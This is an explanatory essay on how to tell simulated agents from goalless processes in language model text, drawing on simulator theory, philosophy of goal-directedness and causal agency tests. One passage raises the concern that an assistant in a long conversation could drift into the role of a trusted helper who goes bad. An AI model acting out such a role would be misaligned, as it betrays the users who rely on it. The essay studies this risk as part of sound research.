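# Telling simulated agents from simulated processes in language model output

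## What can a language model simulate, and what in the text could be an agent?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how a text will continue. From training on an enormous collection of documents, it learns enough about people, places and things to continue almost any text plausibly. It can describe the actions of a character with a goal, such as a tenant trying to get a deposit back, or the course of a thunderstorm, which has no goal. Philosophers and AI researchers call something an agent, roughly, when it steers events towards a goal. A simulated process, by contrast, changes over time by rules that take no account of where the changes lead. The tenant and the thunderstorm are easy to tell apart, but in some texts it is unclear what is steering events, or whether anything is.

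### How the text gets made

A model handles text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or an emoji. The text so far is the context, and the part of it that a person supplies at the start is the prompt. For any context, written w₁ … wₙ, the model gives each possible next token a probability:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

After "The capital of France is", almost all of the probability sits on "Paris". After "Her name was", it spreads over thousands of names.

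To turn the model's probabilities into text, a second, much simpler program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and passes the longer context back to the model. The model then produces new probabilities, and the loop repeats, often thousands of times. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) call the combination of the trained model, this loop and any interface built on top a "simulator".

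They mainly mean the base model, which has learned only to predict text. Commercial assistants go through further training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can produce. The trained model can still simulate other things. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, for a poem about cats but left out the usual chat formatting. The model simulated a Jupyter notebook (a type of file that mixes code and notes) instead of writing a poem. It treated the request as a field in the file and went on to fill in closing brackets, a programming language and a version number.

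### Simulator and simulacrum

In 2022 a writer using the pseudonym janus proposed the vocabulary that most later work uses. People had given conflicting answers about whether GPT-3, then the best-known language model, was an agent, since it would argue for a cause in one text and against it in the next. janus distinguished the simulator, which is a fixed rule for extending text, from the simulacra (singular: simulacrum), which are the things whose course the extended text follows, such as characters, storms, machines or plots. Goals, knowledge and stupidity belong to particular simulacra.

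In janus's analogy, a language model corresponds to the laws of physics. A student who fails an algebra exam obeys the same laws of physics as a student who passes, so the failure doesn't show that the laws are bad at algebra. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) draws the practical consequence that when researchers report that language models cannot do something, they have established only that they failed to find a simulated entity that can.

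The Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a simpler example of the same point. Its only rule is that a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. From the right starting arrangement, a shape called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, although the rule contains nothing about gliders. According to janus, some patterns on the grid may be worth describing as agents, but they are a minority of what the rule can produce.

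From this picture, janus drew the bolder claim that a system trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims, and things with no aims at all. Training scores the model on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, regardless of whose purposes that token served. A line from a pacifist's letter counts the same as a line from a warlord's, and so does the year in a timestamp, which isn't an agent's action. Better prediction therefore does not favour simulacra with any particular goal. It does not favour competent ones either, since a strong predictor of chess games has to predict the blunders of weak players. The only limit is that a model cannot simulate an agent more capable than its own power allows. janus called the claim the prediction orthogonality thesis, after an older thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

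The argument is good, but it only concerns what the training objective rewards. janus openly assumed that the trained network sticks to prediction, which could be false for some networks. The argument also doesn't establish how often a model will simulate one kind of thing rather than another, which depends on the training documents and the prompt.

The physics comparison misleads in one respect, because a page of text describes only part of a situation. In the Game of Life, the grid is the whole world and determines the next state. A weather report, however, may give a storm's wind speed but leave out the temperature of the sea beneath it, so the model has to treat the text as incomplete evidence about the situation.

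The word "simulator" also doesn't imply that a small working copy of the storm runs inside the network. Shanahan and colleagues take no stand on whether simulacra are explicitly represented there. A model can't predict some texts by replaying events in order. For example, a document might print a cryptographic hash (a scrambled fingerprint of a message, easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse) and then the message itself. The writer had the message first, but a model reading from left to right gets the hash first, so retracing the writer's steps doesn't help it.

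### Role-play, and characters who are not settled in advance

Shanahan and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of acting. A chat system begins with hidden text that sets a scene and describes a character, usually a helpful assistant, followed by some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is whatever that character would say next. So when the system says that it is sorry, or that it wants to be free, a reader can describe the character as having wishes and beliefs without attributing them to the underlying model.

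Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an actor in improvised theatre, whose character takes shape as the scene goes on, rather than one who has studied a part beforehand. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot gives answers that agree with its earlier ones and, when the guesser gives up, names an object that fits them all. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. They point out that it could choose one by writing the name down somewhere the guesser cannot see. They say that the possible objects, and likewise the possible characters, exist in "superposition" until the text rules some of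 them out.

This matters to anyone looking for goals, because a character's goal early in a story may be no more settled than the object in the guessing game. Two continuations of one prompt can contain two people who share a name but want different things.

Role-play is an account of characters, so it fits a storm or a notebook file awkwardly. "Simulacrum" is the broader term. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the network itself has any agency. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from that one to the idea that an alien agent wears the characters as masks, and do not settle on any.

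### Four texts

A storm in a weather bulletin is among the least agent-like things a language model can simulate. The prompt gives the name of a weather office, a time, and the storm's position, central pressure and wind speed. The model then describes the next several hours, in which the storm turns north, crosses the coast and weakens.

The next text is a session at a Linux terminal, the window in which a person types commands to a computer and reads the output. In December 2022, Jonas Degrave prompted ChatGPT to act as one. Willison (2022) reports in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* that Degrave ran increasingly complex sequences of commands and got surprisingly realistic output, ending with replies from imagined versions of ChatGPT. No Linux machine was running, but the text followed the course that a session on a real one would have taken.

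A prompt might describe a courier who has to get a parcel to a flat across the river by noon. In one continuation, the courier finds the bridge closed, curses, and runs for the ferry. The courier looks like a clear case of an agent.

The disaster story is a less clear case. A dam stands above a town, an engineer has found a crack in it, and the council does not want to hear about it. Given the genre, a flood is almost certain. No character wants one, yet events seem arranged to cause it: the telephone fails, the one sensible councillor is away, and the rain sets in.

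### One text, several candidates

A storm has no aims, but the wording of a storm bulletin can suggest a forecaster who wants people on the coast to know what is coming. The bulletin might put the evacuation notice at the top, use "life-threatening" instead of "strong", and repeat the time of high tide. Literary critics call the writer whom a text suggests, as distinct from the person who wrote it, the implied author. When a language model writes the bulletin, there is no actual forecaster, but the text still implies one, and the next sentence depends on that forecaster's aims as well as on the storm's behaviour. If the storm weakens, the wind speeds in the text should fall, but the warnings may stay up for a while because a careful forecaster does not cancel them early.

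Readers seem to imagine a narrator out of habit. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) draws on work by Y. B. Popova, who argues that readers of a novel build a narrating consciousness in collaboration with the text and feel guided by that consciousness. The paper adds that no particular person or group is behind the words of a generated text. The feeling of being guided is weak evidence of an aim behind the text, since part of that feeling comes from the reader.

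The better evidence concerns how models represent the implied author. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting the next word sometimes forms a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of agents mentioned in it, and that this representation shapes what the model writes. Documents on the internet constantly contradict one another, but a single document is mostly consistent because one person wrote it with one set of beliefs and some purpose. A model that infers what sort of person is writing will therefore predict the rest of the document better.

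Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia with three types of imaginary author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article was a string of ten propositions from one author, whose type was not labeled. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-believer, 33% with a B-believer, and 36% only with an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

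The authors in the encyclopedia do not want anything and only recite propositions. If the three kinds of author were replaced with three climates, and the propositions with daily weather readings, the same network would presumably learn to recognise the climate. The encyclopedia result shows that a model can recover the hidden source of a text, but that source need not be an agent.

Andreas takes his evidence about aims from other people's experiments. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The unit predicted whether film reviews were favourable with 92% accuracy, and setting it to an extreme value made the generated reviews very positive or very negative. This comes closer to an intention, since a reviewer means to convey an attitude. Lin and colleagues asked models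 questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong, using prompts that did not contain the correct answers. About 38% of the models' answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

The professor example is stronger evidence that the model infers a goal, but the prompt included both a description of the professor's purpose and truthful sample answers, so it is hard to tell which produced the result. Another possible explanation is that sober prose tends to appear alongside true statements in the training documents, whatever the writers' goals. Andreas acknowledges that the experiments reveal only narrow slices of belief and desire, and that some training text comes from automated processes with no intention behind it. On balance, the experiments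 give good reason to think that a model's predictions depend on a guess about the writer, and some reason to think that the guess can include what the writer is trying to do.

Andreas also reports a study by Li and colleagues, which found that models reading laboratory instructions kept track of whether a beaker was full or empty. When the researchers edited that internal record to make the beaker empty, the models no longer wrote instructions to pour from it. Andreas counts the record as a belief about the beaker, but one could equally call it the state of the beaker, which has no beliefs. The two readings predict the same text as long as the writer is right about the beaker.

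Fiction can add several candidate agents to a text. Marks and colleagues give the example of a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. They argue that to write what David does next, the model has to keep track of what Linda, David and the story's implicit author each want. David wants the job, but the author may want him to regret it. One simulated mind can also contain another. Milička mentions an experiment in which a model simulated an expert, who simulated a child, who simulated the mind of a friend.

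In the disaster story, it matters whether an error comes from the character, the implied author or the model. Suppose the engineer misreads a gauge. The engineer may be tired, in which case the mistake belongs to the character. The implied author may need the dam to fail by chapter nine. Or the model may be bad at arithmetic, in which case the error belongs to nobody in the story or behind it. The words on the page are the same in all three cases. Marks and colleagues use the phrase "narrative agency" for the influence of a storyline on its characters, and they are unsure whether it counts as agency. They worry that an assistant in a long conversation might drift into the role of a trusted helper who goes bad, without the character ever having planned it. An implied author could also introduce a goal into a text whose prompt asked for none.

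Some evidence suggests that language models do not keep plot and character separate. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments that switched off particular features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that researchers can label by topic. Switching off features connected with agency damaged the order of events in stories more than switching off features connected with events. The paper describes its interpretation as tentative, and the labels are imperfect. If the interpretation is correct, a model may produce even the flood in the disaster story partly through mechanisms it uses for people.

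### Naming the candidate

We can't say whether a text contains an agent until we specify which thing in it we mean. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the same system can count as an agent in one reference frame and not in another. An observer has to set the frame before judging, by deciding where the system ends and its environment begins, what would make it the source of its own actions, what would count as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

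Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong for simulated things. Nobody could learn much by treating every third word of the bulletin as a candidate agent, whereas treating the forecaster as one helps to explain why the warnings come first. They do allow that usefulness might guide the choice. And a verdict that depends on a frame can still be right or wrong once the frame is fixed. For the four texts, reasonable choices would include these:

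| Text | Candidate | Its actions | Its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm bulletin | The storm | Changes in track, pressure and wind | Sea temperature, coastline, winds higher up |
| Storm bulletin | The implied forecaster | Choice and order of warnings | The storm, the people on the coast |
| Terminal session | The simulated machine | Lines of output | Commands, stored files |
| Courier story | The courier | Routes, calls, waiting | Streets, the river, the clock |
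| Disaster story | The engineer | Inspections, warnings | The dam, the council, the weather |
| Disaster story | The implied author | What happens next, and to whom | The characters so far, the expected reader |

One entity's action can be part of another's surroundings. The closed bridge is an obstacle for the courier, but closing it is an action of the implied author. To test whether a candidate changes its behaviour when the consequences change, an experimenter has to alter something in the last column and watch the third. An experimenter who confuses the two rows of the disaster story will alter the wrong thing.

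We also have to say when a simulated agent begins and ends. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the thing a user converses with is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware running it. By the same reasoning, the courier who runs for the ferry exists in one continuation of the prompt. Another continuation may contain a different courier, who opens the parcel and sells what is inside. What one of these couriers wants is a separate question from how often the prompt produces a courier who wants the parcel delivered, and experimenters can mistake an answer to either question for an answer to the other.

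## How does pursuing a goal differ from merely reaching an end state?

A courier who gets to the flat by noon and a storm that dies out over land both reach an end state, but most people would say that only the courier was trying to. In 1890 the American psychologist William James proposed telling such cases apart by putting something in the way.

James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move in a straight line if nothing stops them. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it forever, even though they could reach the magnet by going round the card's edge. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way to reach Juliet. He changes his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not end at the magnet.

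Sometimes the way around an obstacle leads away from the goal at first. Air bubbles that rise into an upside-down jar of water stay trapped under the glass. A frog in the same jar will swim back down, away from the air it needs, until it finds the rim and gets out.

We can test whether something is pursuing a goal by checking whether it varies its means to reach a fixed end, without concluding that it has a mind. In 1890, James took such behavior as the mark of a mind, but physiologists had already found that a headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot and, if they amputate that foot, will often use the left one instead.

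The test needs care when applied to a character, because the model may invent the detour as well as the character's decision to take it. Romeo's wall has a top whether or not he looks for it, but the model may have made up the courier's ferry only when the plot required one. An invented detour is weaker evidence that the courier is pursuing a goal. Fixing the streets, bridges and timetables in the prompt mostly avoids this problem.

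### The cybernetic account

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose without mentioning minds. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals.

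Rosenblueth and colleagues look only at what goes into an object and what comes out. They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if it is active and an observer may interpret it as directed at some final condition. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and use examples to narrow it. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed at any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in its own right.

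The torpedo steers by negative feedback, in which the gap between its heading and the target's position controls the rudder so that the gap shrinks. But a machine that overcorrects will swing wider and wider until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to what happens in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand shakes more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient was still trying to drink, so a system can pursue an end that it never reaches.

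Later philosophers, among them R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, refined the account. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, boils their versions down to two conditions:

- Plasticity: the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- Persistence: when a disturbance (within some range) would otherwise prevent the outcome, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course.

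A hunting falcon meets both conditions because it can start from anywhere in the field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves. The conditions don't depend on where the system came from, so a machine that fell together by accident could have a goal. This makes the account easy to apply to simulacra, which have no evolutionary history.

### A marble, a river, a storm and a thermostat

A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and if flicked up the side, it rolls back down. On a loose reading that is plasticity and persistence, yet hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. Nagel added a further requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude such cases. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds it somewhat obscure, but roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently, so that linking them takes some special organisation. A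 torpedo's steering meets this requirement because an engineer could have wired the rudder to turn the other way, whereas gravity and the slope of the bowl leave the marble only one way to respond to a flick.

The rule about energy also excludes the marble, since the energy comes from whoever lifted it. But it excludes too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a soaring bird as passive because it rides on moving air, yet the bird may well be hunting. The rule also doesn't help with fiction, where nobody keeps track of the courier's energy.

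A river is a better imitation of an agent. If a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises behind it and spills over at the lowest point, much as Romeo gets over his wall. But the water goes only where gravity and pressure push it, and the sea has no influence on the route. If someone dug a deep enough pit inland, the river would pour into that instead. James observed that inanimate things in general end up somewhere else when conditions change, whereas an agent tends to end up in the same place by other means. The choice of obstacle therefore matters, because an experimenter who tested a river only with landslides could wrongly conclude that it was pursuing the sea.

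Storms die out from many starting points and along many tracks, which is a kind of plasticity, but they have no persistence. If a weakening storm drifts back over warm water, it strengthens again, and nothing in the storm acts to resume the decline.

The thermostat meets both conditions. It brings a room to twenty degrees from fifteen or from eighteen, and if someone opens a window, it runs the boiler for longer. Anyone who accepts the cybernetic account should therefore accept that a thermostat has a goal, in a modest sense. The doubt arises if an electrician connects the switch to an air conditioner. The thermostat will keep closing the switch as the room gets colder, whereas a person would soon stop. Formal causal models of agency depend on how a system responds to changes of this kind.

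### Goals that are never reached

Plasticity and persistence are easiest to see in a system that reaches its goal. Tugby takes up an objection by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole that no mouse ever comes out of. The cat is after a mouse, but its crouching would look the same if it were after a bird.

The obvious fix is to define the cat's goal by what the cat would have done. On this definition, the cat is crouching to catch a mouse if and only if, had a mouse appeared, the cat would have caught it, adjusting to the mouse's movements as necessary. Tugby argues that definitions of this kind keep running into counterexamples, and that philosophers trying to define properties like fragility have also revised their definitions repeatedly, only to find new counterexamples.

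Suppose that if the mouse had appeared, the owner would have offered the cat some salmon at that moment. The cat would have forgotten the mouse, so the definition implies that it was never after one. Requiring the cat's psychology to stay the same for long enough solves this problem, but not the problem of outside interference. Tugby imagines a bird of prey whose victims cast confusing shadows, so it regularly wounds them when it means to kill. The definition can also count too many things as goals. The cat would have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, but it was not crouching there for cream.

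Adding that the cat would succeed if there were no obstacles doesn't fix the definition. Nobody could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is just whatever stops the cat from succeeding, the definition reduces to the trivial claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

Tugby does not claim to have shown that every such definition must fail, but suggests treating goal-directedness as a real power of certain complex systems, one that explains what they would do in other circumstances. On this view, what a system would do indicates its goal but does not define it. This accounts well for goals that are never reached, since a power can exist without ever having its effect. It is less clear what would have the power in a generated story, where the courier has no body.

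I think the counterexamples matter more to experimenters than the proposed fix does, and they can serve as a list of ways to get a wrong result.

 

An experimenter can rerun a language model's story from the sentence before the courier reaches the bridge, this time with the bridge closed, which is impossible with a real cat. But closing the bridge may also change the courier's goal, as the salmon changed the cat's, so that the courier gives up. And a courier who runs for the ferry may be trying to escape someone rather than make the delivery.

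### What biologists mean by a goal

Okasha finds that biologists attribute goals in separate senses that are easy to confuse. One covers any process that reliably reaches an endpoint, such as a tadpole turning into a frog or a body holding its temperature. Okasha doubts that these processes have much in common. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb does not help explain how a salmon finds its home stream. People may group such processes together only because each looks like the work of someone with a goal, and psychologists have found that humans, from an early age, see purpose where there is none.

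Okasha thinks the most promising candidate for a real common feature of goal-directed systems is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps bring it about. Tugby objects to proposals of this kind on the grounds that it is hard to see how very simple systems could represent anything. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to have one.

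Researchers who study animal minds use a stricter sense of "goal-directed", in which an action has to come from something like a belief and a desire. An insect flying towards a light is goal-directed only in the looser sense. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for the stricter one. First, the animal must stop acting when it no longer wants the outcome. If a rat trained to press a lever for food keeps pressing after it has been put off the food, the pressing is a habit. Second, the rat must notice when getting the food no longer depends on pressing the lever. Okasha considers this second requirement too demanding for animals.

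Both criteria carry over well to fiction. Suppose a courier in a story is running to catch a ferry with a parcel, and halfway there he gets a call saying that nobody wants it anymore. If he keeps running with no other reason to, the model is probably reproducing a familiar scene about running for ferries rather than simulating someone who is pursuing a goal.

Okasha also gives an example that weakens James's test. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when the detour hides the prey from view, and they seem to study the ground before setting out. Experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, so a single clever detour is poor evidence of a plan.

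Evolutionary biologists also use goals as a figure of speech. They may say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because it wants the queen's offspring to survive. The bee has no such desire, but natural selection has shaped its behaviour as if it did. Goals in this sense resemble functions, except that parts of an animal can have functions while only the whole animal has a goal. A stag's antlers have a function but do not pursue a goal, and the same is true of a simulated terminal's output.

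Okasha argues that the figure of speech works only when an organism's traits all serve one overall end, which he calls unity of purpose. An ant infected with a parasite called the liver fluke lacks this unity. The fluke makes the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and cling to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, so the climbing serves the fluke even though the ant's foraging still serves the ant. A fictional character can lack unity of purpose too, as when a careful engineer suddenly blunders only because the implied author needs a flood.

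### Goals as patterns

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires.

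He thinks the strategy works on many things, including clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician told him always "wants" to find the best way to ground. By that standard, it probably works on the marble too.

Dennett (1991) gives a more exact condition in *Real Patterns*. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point. His example is a frame of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, with random errors added. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the alternation and listing the errors takes fewer, as long as there aren't too many errors. Similarly, "The courier wants the parcel there by noon" may describe a long series of turns, phone calls and sprints more briefly than a list of each one.

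His larger example uses the Game of Life. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew what the arrangement was doing could predict much of its future by looking for good moves, without doing an immense calculation.

Dennett accepts that two people can find different patterns in the same data, such as a simple one with many exceptions and a complicated one with few, and both make money betting on them. So a character's behaviour may support more than one account of what the character wants, with no further fact to decide between them. Tugby's powers would be such a fact, and Okasha's inner states might be too. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the practical lesson for AI is to stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one.

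Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with most of this but proposes a "unity condition" to exclude thermostats. Under this condition, we should attribute a goal only if it groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that one rule covers every episode, so attributing a goal adds nothing. The same is true of a thermostat. An animal that digs, chases and steals meets the condition, because the only thing its actions share is that they tend to get it food.

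Bennett's condition is probably the most useful for generated text, because a reader can check it. Ten couriers who all run for a ferry might be following the same stock scene. If one takes the ferry, another bribes a fisherman and a third phones the recipient to meet halfway, the obvious connection between their actions is that each is trying to deliver the parcel.

The disaster story is harder to judge. Dennett opens *True Believers* with Somerset Maugham's tale of a servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had been expecting him that night. In a later passage, which Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett calls fatalists wrong but almost right. Human affairs do contain patterns that persist despite accidents, and we describe those patterns in terms of what people believe and want. In a disaster story, the fatalist may be right. If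 the engineer mends the telephone, the road washes out and the flood comes anyway. This could be explained by an implied author who wants a flood, or by the generalisation that disaster stories end in disaster. Choosing between these explanations requires comparing how well each predicts the text. Researchers have built numerical measures on Dennett's idea.

### Five properties

A 2021 review of the literature on goal-directedness, written with AI safety in mind, drew out five properties that writers tend to expect of a goal-directed system:

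- Its goal comes from a restricted set. If anything can be a goal, then we can give a score of one to exactly what the marble did and zero to everything else, and the marble becomes a perfect maximiser.
- Supposing the goal helps to explain and predict what the system does, compared with a mechanical description.
- The system adapts its behaviour when its surroundings change.
- It takes long-term consequences into account.
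- It pursues the goal efficiently. It needs only a minimum of ability to succeed, since a poor chess player is trying to win as much as a good one.

These properties summarize what people have written, so they don't settle who is right. The fourth comes almost entirely from writers on AI safety, who worry about systems with long-range plans. But Dennett and most psychologists would attribute a goal to a frog that looks no further ahead than the next fly. Efficiency is a poor guide to fictional characters, because many characters in novels take much longer than they need to do things.

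The table applies the main criteria to one candidate from each of the four texts. All four ends are simple to state, so the restriction on goals does not distinguish them. The terminal is downloading a file and has a list of other servers to try if one does not respond. It does well on the cybernetic conditions but badly on Bennett's, because a single rule covers everything it does.

| Criterion | Storm: dying out | Terminal: finishing the download | Courier: delivering by noon | Implied author: flooding the town |
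|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the end by varied routes | Yes | Yes, by using other servers | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts to obstacles | No | Yes, within a narrow range | Yes | Yes, if a new mishap replaces one that fails |
| Stops when the end loses its value | No | No, someone has to cancel it | Yes, if the courier turns back after the call | Hard to test without changing the genre |
| Goal unites otherwise unrelated episodes (Bennett) | No | No | Yes, if the detours differ enough | Probably |
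| Goal predicts better than rival descriptions (Dennett) | No, physics does better | No, the design does better | Yes | Disputed, since genre may do as well |
| Inner state represents the end (Okasha) | No | Perhaps, as a stored file size | Unknown from the text alone | Unknown from the text alone |
| Looks far ahead | No | No | A few hours | To the end of the story |
| Efficient | Does not apply | Yes | Usually | Often not, because suspense needs delay |

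## Does the simulated thing change its behaviour when the consequences change?

If a heating switch started to cool the room, a person would stop using it, but a thermostat would keep using it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

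Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock might happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Judged only by what they do, both seem well suited to an outcome. Kenton and colleagues use this contrast to criticise an earlier proposal by Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if a goal gives a short description of its behaviour. The rock could pass that test by accident. The test also works poorly for very simple systems, because a goal can't describe a single yes-or-no choice more briefly than stating the choice itself.

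### A mouse on ice

The definition relies on causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that B changes if someone changes A from outside and holds everything else fixed. Such a change is called an intervention, written do(A = a), and it overrides whatever normally determines A.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

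pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it should go right. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If both change, it should go right again.

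An ordinary causal graph cannot show this, because p and q are part of the arrows. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which represents how the first is determined. The mechanism is the decision rule for the mouse's choice, the slipperiness of the ice for its position, and the habits of whoever puts out the cheese for the cheese. The graph can then include an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. This arrow runs from the result back to the choice, opposite to the ordinary arrows. If X causes Y and Y causes Z with no agent involved, there are no arrows between the mechanisms.

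The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, the mouse can't respond, so its failure to respond shows nothing. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing the mouse in the same world many times. A change to a mechanism applies every time, so the mouse can learn about it, and the experimenter looks at the choices the mouse makes once its learning has levelled off.

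### Finding the agent by experiment

Their procedure starts by taking two variables, holding all the others fixed, and checking whether changing the first alters the second. If it does, they draw an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, so there are thirty ordered pairs to check.

Two further checks apply to the arrows between mechanisms. One tests whether the agent values something for its own sake or for what it leads to. The experimenter cuts the thing off from everything it affects and sees whether the agent still responds to changes in how that thing comes about. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so it values its position only as a means to the cheese. Nothing in the graph depends on the cheese, so the mouse must value it for its own sake.

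The other check tests whether the agent responds because of what its action brings about. The experimenter stops the action from affecting the outcome, tells the agent, and sees whether the response stops. If the mouse knows that someone will carry it to a random square whatever it chooses, moving the cheese should no longer change its choice. If the choice still changes, something other than its consequences is causing the change.

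An arrow that passes both checks runs from something an agent wants to a decision the agent makes. Kenton and colleagues treat all decisions and wants connected by such arrows as belonging to one agent.

They prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Fictional characters will often break two of these, namely that an agent always makes the best available choice and that it never switches between equally good options without a reason. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also report some that aren't there. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also criticises it for giving only a yes or no answer, since agency seems to come in degrees.

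### Thermostats and finished policies

A thermostat has a goal in the modest sense of the cybernetic account, but Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent, because it doesn't adapt when the heater becomes a cooler. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues' definition does count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

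They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if the actions had different results. They generally don't count the finished policy as one, because it has stopped learning and won't adapt if the results of its actions change.

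Calling a thermostat and its designers a single agent captures where the thermostat's apparent purpose comes from, even if it sounds strange. Something similar can happen in fiction. If a courier in a generated story runs for the ferry only because thousands of human authors have written that scene, the purpose behind the run belongs to those authors, much as the thermostat's belongs to its designers.

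### The courier, the storm and the story

Kenton and colleagues point out that their method suits software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. Experiments on generated text are even easier, since an experimenter can change a sentence and sample another hundred continuations. The counts below are invented to show what the results might look like.

| Text | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter counts | Before (of 100) | After (of 100) |
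|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier story | A barrier closes the bridge | Courier takes the bridge | 95 | 4 |
| Storm bulletin | The water to the east gets warmer | Storm comes ashore in the bay | 30 | 12 |
| Storm bulletin | The bay now has a town | Storm comes ashore in the bay | 30 | 31 |
| Disaster story | The bay now has a town | Storm comes ashore in the bay | 30 | 88 |

A stream would also stop using a blocked channel, so the courier's change of route doesn't show that he avoids the closed bridge because it no longer leads to the customer. We can test this with a story in which he writes his route on a form and a driver follows it. In a second version, he knows that the driver has other orders and that nobody will read the form. If closing the bridge changes what he writes in the first version but not in the second, he was responding to the consequences.

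Real results would probably be less clear-cut. People fill in forms sensibly even when doing so is pointless, and closed bridges and ferries appear together in so many texts that a model might write "ferry" anyway. An experimenter should look for a much smaller effect in the second version rather than none.

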